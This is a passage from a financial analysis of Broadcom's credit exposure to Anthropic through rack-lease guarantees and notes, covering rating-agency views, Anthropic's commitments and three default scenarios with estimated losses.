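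| 2031 | $0 | $8.7 billion | $52.3 billion | $61.0 billion |

The total peaks at about $75 billion and then falls slowly because the notes grow almost as fast as the guarantees shrink. If Anthropic instead paid its entire rent in notes until it reached the limit, the total would peak at about $101 billion in late 2028. If it never issued a note, the peak would be $66.7 billion.

In 2027, most of Broadcom's exposure is to racks it could sell after a default, but by 2031 most of it is to notes that have little collateral, as far as is known.

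These are maximums, and Broadcom would lose money only if Anthropic defaulted. The June lenders charged 2.75 percentage points more on debt that Broadcom didn't support than on most of the debt it did, which gives a rough price for that risk. On $75 billion, that comes to about $2.1 billion a year. This is probably too high for the guarantees, because the unsupported debt was also last in line for repayment, but it could be too low for the notes.

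The $114.5 billion excludes Broadcom's Anthropic shares and its large orders with its own suppliers, some of them presumably for Anthropic's chips. If Broadcom keeps racks and leases them to Anthropic itself, it will also have paid to build machines that it may have to rent to someone else for less. This risk was still small in August, when Broadcom had only $3.1 billion of property, plant and equipment and $8.7 billion of miscellaneous long-term assets.

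### What Broadcom could afford

Broadcom had $24.0 billion of cash on 2 August and $59.4 billion of debt on its balance sheet, down from $65.1 billion of debt nine months earlier. In the quarter that ended that day, it made a net profit of $13.1 billion and had free cash flow of $13.7 billion, which is cash from operations minus spending on buildings and equipment. At that rate, or about $55 billion a year, the $75 billion peak in the model equals around 16 months of free cash flow.

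Broadcom could also free up cash quickly by halting share buybacks, on which it spent $8.5 billion in the six months to 3 May. Its dividend costs another $3.1 billion a quarter. Broadcom can easily cover its interest bill, since operating income in the latest quarter was about 20 times as large.

A loss on the guarantees would reduce Broadcom's profits as much as an equal loss on the notes, but it would hurt the company sooner. If October's lenders called on the guarantee, Broadcom would have to find cash to pay them and might have to borrow it in a hurry. It wouldn't need new cash if Anthropic failed to repay a note, because it would be writing off rent it had never received on machines it had paid for long before.

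However, Broadcom's cash flow increasingly depends on Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026) put Anthropic's share of Broadcom's 2027 AI chip revenue at more than 40%, slightly above what Mizuho's forecast implies. Without Anthropic's business, Broadcom would need more than sixteen months to generate the cash it now generates in that time.

### What used racks would fetch

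Broadcom's loss on the guarantees would depend mainly on the price of used TPU racks, which have almost no price history. Google has kept most of its TPUs in its own data centres and rented out time on them, so few have ever come up for sale.

Lenders seem reluctant to rely on the hardware's value. The rating agency KBRA argues in *AI Credit* that the quality of such loans depends less on the chips than on the durability of the cash flow from the business using them. American data centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but AI leases are getting shorter to match the useful life of the computers. The June leases last five years, and the rent over that time should repay the lenders even if the racks are worth nothing at the end.

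The October guarantee pays only if the racks sell for less than 72.5% of the unpaid lease amounts, so we can calculate how fast the racks would have to lose value before Broadcom owed anything. Suppose the racks cost $100 and Anthropic pays off $20 a year, ignoring interest.

| Years before default | Unpaid lease | Price below which Broadcom pays | Broadcom pays if racks lose 25% a year | Broadcom pays if racks lose 50% a year |
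|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $58.00 | $0 | $8.00 |
| 2 | $60 | $43.50 | $0 | $18.50 |
| 3 | $40 | $29.00 | $0 | $16.50 |
| 4 | $20 | $14.50 | $0 | $8.25 |

Broadcom breaks even if the racks lose about a third of their value each year. If they lose less, Anthropic's rent reduces the debt fast enough that Broadcom would owe nothing if Anthropic defaulted at the end of any year. If they lose half their value each year, a default would be worst for Broadcom after two or three years, when the racks have lost most of their value but much of the debt remains.

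A forced sale could fetch much less than the racks would normally be worth. Racks that had lost only a quarter of their value after a year would be worth $75. If Broadcom had to sell them quickly for 40% less, they would bring in $45, and Broadcom would owe $13.

The most likely buyer would be Google or another company that already uses TPUs. It would probably leave the racks where they are, because the racks need a site with enough power and cooling. The June racks are going into sites linked to Fluidstack, so their resale value will depend partly on the fees at those sites.

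Broadcom's right in the June deal to take over a lease could protect it if the racks would otherwise sell for very little. If it took over a lease with $20 billion of rent outstanding and found another customer willing to pay 60% as much, it would lose $8 billion. On October's terms, a sale of the racks for $4 billion would cost it $10.5 billion, so taking over the lease would be better. But if a buyer paid $12 billion, Broadcom would owe only $2.5 billion. Taking over the lease would also protect the junior lenders from losses they had agreed to bear.

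Used racks would probably find takers now, because computing capacity is scarce. But current demand is a poor guide to their price in 2029, especially if one of the largest buyers of computing has failed.

### How the rating agencies see it

Broadcom has an A- credit rating, three steps above the lowest investment grade. *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors* (Miller, 2026) reports that S&P described the June deal as negative for Broadcom's credit, but that the rating stayed the same.

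Rating agencies have to decide whether a guarantee counts as debt. In August, Bank of America's analysts lowered their recommendation on Broadcom's debt to neutral. According to Longport's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom*, they wrote that S&P was initially leaning towards treating residual value guarantees as debt. All three main agencies had given Broadcom a positive outlook, meaning they might raise its rating, and the analysts thought those outlooks were now at risk. Two months later, Bank of America was helping to arrange the October loan.

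S&P was more lenient with a similar promise from Meta, which had guaranteed part of the value of a data centre it owned with the investment firm Blue Owl. S&P added nothing to Meta's debt because an appraiser had valued the site at far more than the guarantee, according to the bond-market magazine IFR. The same reasoning could help Broadcom only if S&P expects the racks to stay worth comfortably more than the guaranteed price. On October's terms, they would have to lose much less than a third of their value every year, which is harder to assume about racks than about a building.

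If S&P counted both guarantees at their limits, Broadcom's debt would rise from $59.4 billion to about $132 billion. That would take it from 0.8 to 1.8 times the company's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which are running at roughly $73 billion. Broadcom could carry that much debt fairly easily as long as its earnings held up, but part of the agencies' concern is that the guarantees would fall due when earnings were dropping.

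### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic is much stronger than its reported losses suggest. Its loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 came from the non-cash charge on Amazon's notes. According to Mowshowitz, its cash flow over the same six months was positive $3.9 billion, and it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised in its history. Its operating results, which exclude that charge, are close to break-even despite the third-quarter loss.

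The commitments are a more serious problem than the losses. Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion covers computing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reports that the final prospectus puts all of Anthropic's contractual commitments at $900.9 billion. Of that, $186.2 billion depends on conditions or can be cancelled, leaving about $715 billion firm, some $33 billion more than in the filing of 2 November.

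Anthropic's spending commitments run to 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. One fund manager told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic had committed to spend $900 billion over two years, which is far too high.

Anthropic has almost $250 billion in cash, before subtracting fees and recent spending, which is more than three times its commitments for the next year. That would cover everything due until some time in 2029 if payments after the first year are spread evenly and revenue covers salaries and other costs.

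Beyond that, Anthropic would have to pay from revenue. After subtracting its cash, it has about $203 billion of commitments to pay by the end of 2030, or $48 billion a year. Its revenue is running at $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would have about $20 billion a year for everything else, and short-term computing alone would cost that much at the third quarter's pace. It would also reach 2031 with no cash and about $449 billion of commitments still ahead. So Anthropic doesn't need spectacular growth to pay Broadcom for the next few years, but its revenue does have to grow before long.

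Anthropic's customers have made few promises to match its commitment to pay for computing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time, while Anthropic has to keep paying. A rival with a clearly better model could take a large share of Anthropic's revenue within months.

Lenders without Broadcom's support see Anthropic as a fairly risky borrower. In June, KBRA rated the part of the $35 billion financing that Broadcom did not support BB+, one step below investment grade. The agency had limited information, according to 许 (2026) in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, which draws on documents seen by the Financial Times. It had figures for revenue and adjusted operating income but not free cash flow, and it used a risk score instead of a full financial model. It also did not receive the detailed terms of the $42 billion note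 facility, although that much new debt could change what other lenders recover.

Moody's, S&P and Fitch had not rated Anthropic by 23 November, when the Journal reported that managers of large bond funds expected a rating in the BB range. Blackstone had earlier expected a better rating but had also come to expect one below investment grade, according to EconoTimes' *Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026). Blackstone's opinion matters because the firm has committed $9 billion to the October racks without a guarantee.

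Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management was more positive. He thought Anthropic's balance sheet would support an investment-grade rating at its current level of debt, but that the agencies would also look at its commitments, its short history and its circular dealings with suppliers. *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”* (董, 2026), which reports his view, also reports that Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line from banks led by Morgan Stanley. The banks hold collateral that they will release if at least two of the three main agencies rate Anthropic investment grade. If Anthropic were rated BB, the banks would keep the collateral and, in a bankruptcy, have first claim on it, ahead of any notes held by Broadcom that lacked the same security.

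### Why the losses would come together

Broadcom's two guarantees and its notes all depend on Anthropic, so the chance that all three go wrong together is the chance that Anthropic defaults. If they depended on three unrelated companies, each with a 10% chance of default, the chance of all three going wrong would be 1 in 1,000.

If Anthropic lost customers in 2028 and couldn't raise money on good terms, it would start paying rent with notes. Broadcom would then collect less cash while lending to a weakening company, and Anthropic would also order fewer chips. If Anthropic then stopped paying rent, the SPVs' lenders would turn to Broadcom for payment, and Broadcom would have to sell or rent out the racks in a market that had just lost a major user of TPUs.

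Broadcom would still have to pay its suppliers for parts it had ordered for future chips. It could use some of them for other customers, but probably not many if AI spending had fallen generally. Investors who had lost money on Anthropic's junior debt would be slow to finance racks for OpenAI, so Broadcom would lose more sales.

Several of the companies that might help would have losses of their own, because Google and Apollo each hold more than one role in the June deal, as Cape Fear Advisors notes. Google has the money to buy used racks, but by then its Anthropic shares would have collapsed, and it might already have too much computing capacity.

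The cause of the failure would affect Broadcom's sales as well as the price of the racks. If Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI or Google, Broadcom could win back some of the lost sales, because it designs chips for both. If demand for AI computing fell everywhere, Broadcom's other customers would cut their orders too.

### Three scenarios

The scenarios below use these assumptions, several of which are guesses.

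- The delivery dates and rent payments are the same as in the model of Broadcom's exposure, and the notes and guarantees cover different racks.
- The June guarantee follows October's formula at 83% instead of 72.5%, and October's unpaid lease amounts start at $60 billion, the figure at which 72.5% equals $43.5 billion.
- In the third scenario, Anthropic pays a third of its rent to Broadcom in notes and then defaults on everything at the end of 2028.
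- "Middling" means that racks sell for 50% of the unpaid lease amounts and notes recover 50 cents on the dollar. "Low" means 15% for the racks, about what Nortel's customer NETtel fetched relative to its loan, and 20 cents for the notes.
- Without the default, Anthropic would have bought $42 billion of chips a year, on which Broadcom would have made a 50% gross margin. Other customers replace half of those sales in the middling case and none in the low case.
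- The restricted cash is worth nothing, since its size is unknown, and Broadcom breaks even on any racks that it owns and leases to Anthropic itself.

| Broadcom's loss | 1. Anthropic pays in full | 2. Pays partly in notes, then repays | 3. Defaults, middling resale | 3. Defaults, low resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June guarantee | $0 | $0 | $6.9 billion | $14.3 billion |
| October guarantee | $0 | $0 | $10.8 billion | $27.6 billion |
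| Notes | $0 | $0 | $9.1 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Total credit loss | $0 | $0 | $26.8 billion | $56.4 billion |
| Gross profit lost in the first year | $0 | $0 | $10.5 billion | $21.0 billion |

#### 1. Anthropic pays in full

If Anthropic pays all its rent in cash, the guarantees fall to zero. Broadcom pays nothing on them and sells more chips than it otherwise would have. This is the most likely outcome for at least the next two years because Anthropic has so much cash.

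#### 2. Anthropic pays partly in notes

Broadcom gets about $8.4 billion less cash each year, or 15% of its current free cash flow. By the end of 2031, Anthropic owes Broadcom about $52 billion. If Broadcom had borrowed at 5% to replace the missing cash, it would owe about $47 billion by then. It would therefore gain almost $5 billion if Anthropic repaid everything.

That profit depends on one very large repayment after years without cash interest. Until then, Broadcom's shareholders would have to trust the profit reported in its accounts. If the financing were converted into shares, Broadcom would have to sell tens of billions of dollars of Anthropic stock without pushing down the price.

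#### 3. Anthropic defaults

In the middle case, Broadcom loses the equivalent of about six months of free cash flow at its latest pace. It would owe the lenders $17.7 billion, which it could only just pay from the cash it held in August.

In the low case, the credit loss is about a year of Broadcom's free cash flow, and Broadcom has to pay $41.9 billion of it to lenders. It would probably need to borrow while its credit rating was under review and it was losing its biggest chip customer. Shareholders would suffer badly, but the software business and the remaining chip customers should bring in enough for the company to survive.

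The timing of a default has only a modest effect on Broadcom's loss. If Anthropic defaulted a year earlier, Broadcom would lose about $60 billion in the low case, because the larger guarantees would more than offset the smaller notes. Even if the racks and notes were worthless at the end of 2028, Broadcom would lose $70.4 billion, well short of $114.5 billion.

The assumption about racks that Broadcom owns could be the most generous one. If Broadcom keeps most of the $125.2 billion lease on its own books, Anthropic would still owe about $75 billion of rent at the end of 2028. Broadcom would get the machines back, but it would bear the full loss if their value had fallen, with no junior lenders to share it.

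### The case that the risk is modest

Broadcom is better protected than the size of its promises suggests. Its protections are Anthropic's restricted cash, its own rights over the guaranteed racks after a default, and outside investors who take the first losses. Anthropic's shareholders also rank behind the notes. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, and the whole note facility is less than 3% of that. Anthropic could repay the $42 billion by selling new shares. Even if its value fell by 90%, its shareholders might prefer a painful share sale to losing everything.

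GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* argues that a company can't repay debt with a high share price and needs free cash flow. That is too strong for a company that raised almost $118 billion from investors in a single week, but a falling company may find that nobody will buy its shares, as Winstar's lenders discovered. GlobalCapital also considers Anthropic a much more concentrated bet than SpaceX. The right to convert the notes has the same limitation as a high share price, since it loses value as Broadcom's need for protection grows.

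The best argument for the guarantees is the profit Broadcom makes on the chips. At $11.7 billion a gigawatt, the 2.8 gigawatts in the June and October deals would bring in about $33 billion of revenue, and $16.4 billion of gross profit at a 50% margin. The guarantees would cost Broadcom $17.7 billion in the middling default case and $41.9 billion in the low case. If all those sales depended on the guarantees, Broadcom would come out ahead on average as long as the chance of the low case was below 39%.

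That calculation makes the deal look better than it is, because Anthropic would have bought some of the chips anyway. If only half the sales depended on the guarantees, Broadcom would risk the same $41.9 billion to earn $8.2 billion, and the break-even chance would fall to about 20%. Few lenders would put the chance of Anthropic defaulting by the end of 2028 that high, let alone the chance of it defaulting when racks are nearly worthless. On these numbers, the guarantees look like a large but reasonable gamble for Broadcom.

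### What more deals would add

Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would rise if it made several guaranteed deals like these in a short time, according to KSL. Broadcom announced its second guaranteed deal less than five months after the first, and the second was almost twice as large.

Broadcom's whole programme with Apollo and Blackstone would cost roughly $700 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share of the financing throughout as it did in the first two deals, its guarantees would add up to between $480 billion and $580 billion. It would never have quite that much at risk, because some of the early guarantees would have shrunk by the time it signed the last, but even half would be more than four years of its current free cash flow.

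Other customers would make up part of that total, which would reduce Broadcom's dependence on Anthropic. OpenAI, the only other customer Broadcom has named, competes for the same users and also relies on investors' money. A guarantee for OpenAI would help Broadcom if Anthropic failed because OpenAI had beaten it, but would add to Broadcom's losses if demand fell for both.

Before that happens, lenders may become more resistant, because the more guarantees Broadcom gives, the less each one is worth to a new lender. If rating agencies began counting the guarantees as debt and lowered Broadcom's rating, its own borrowing would also cost more.
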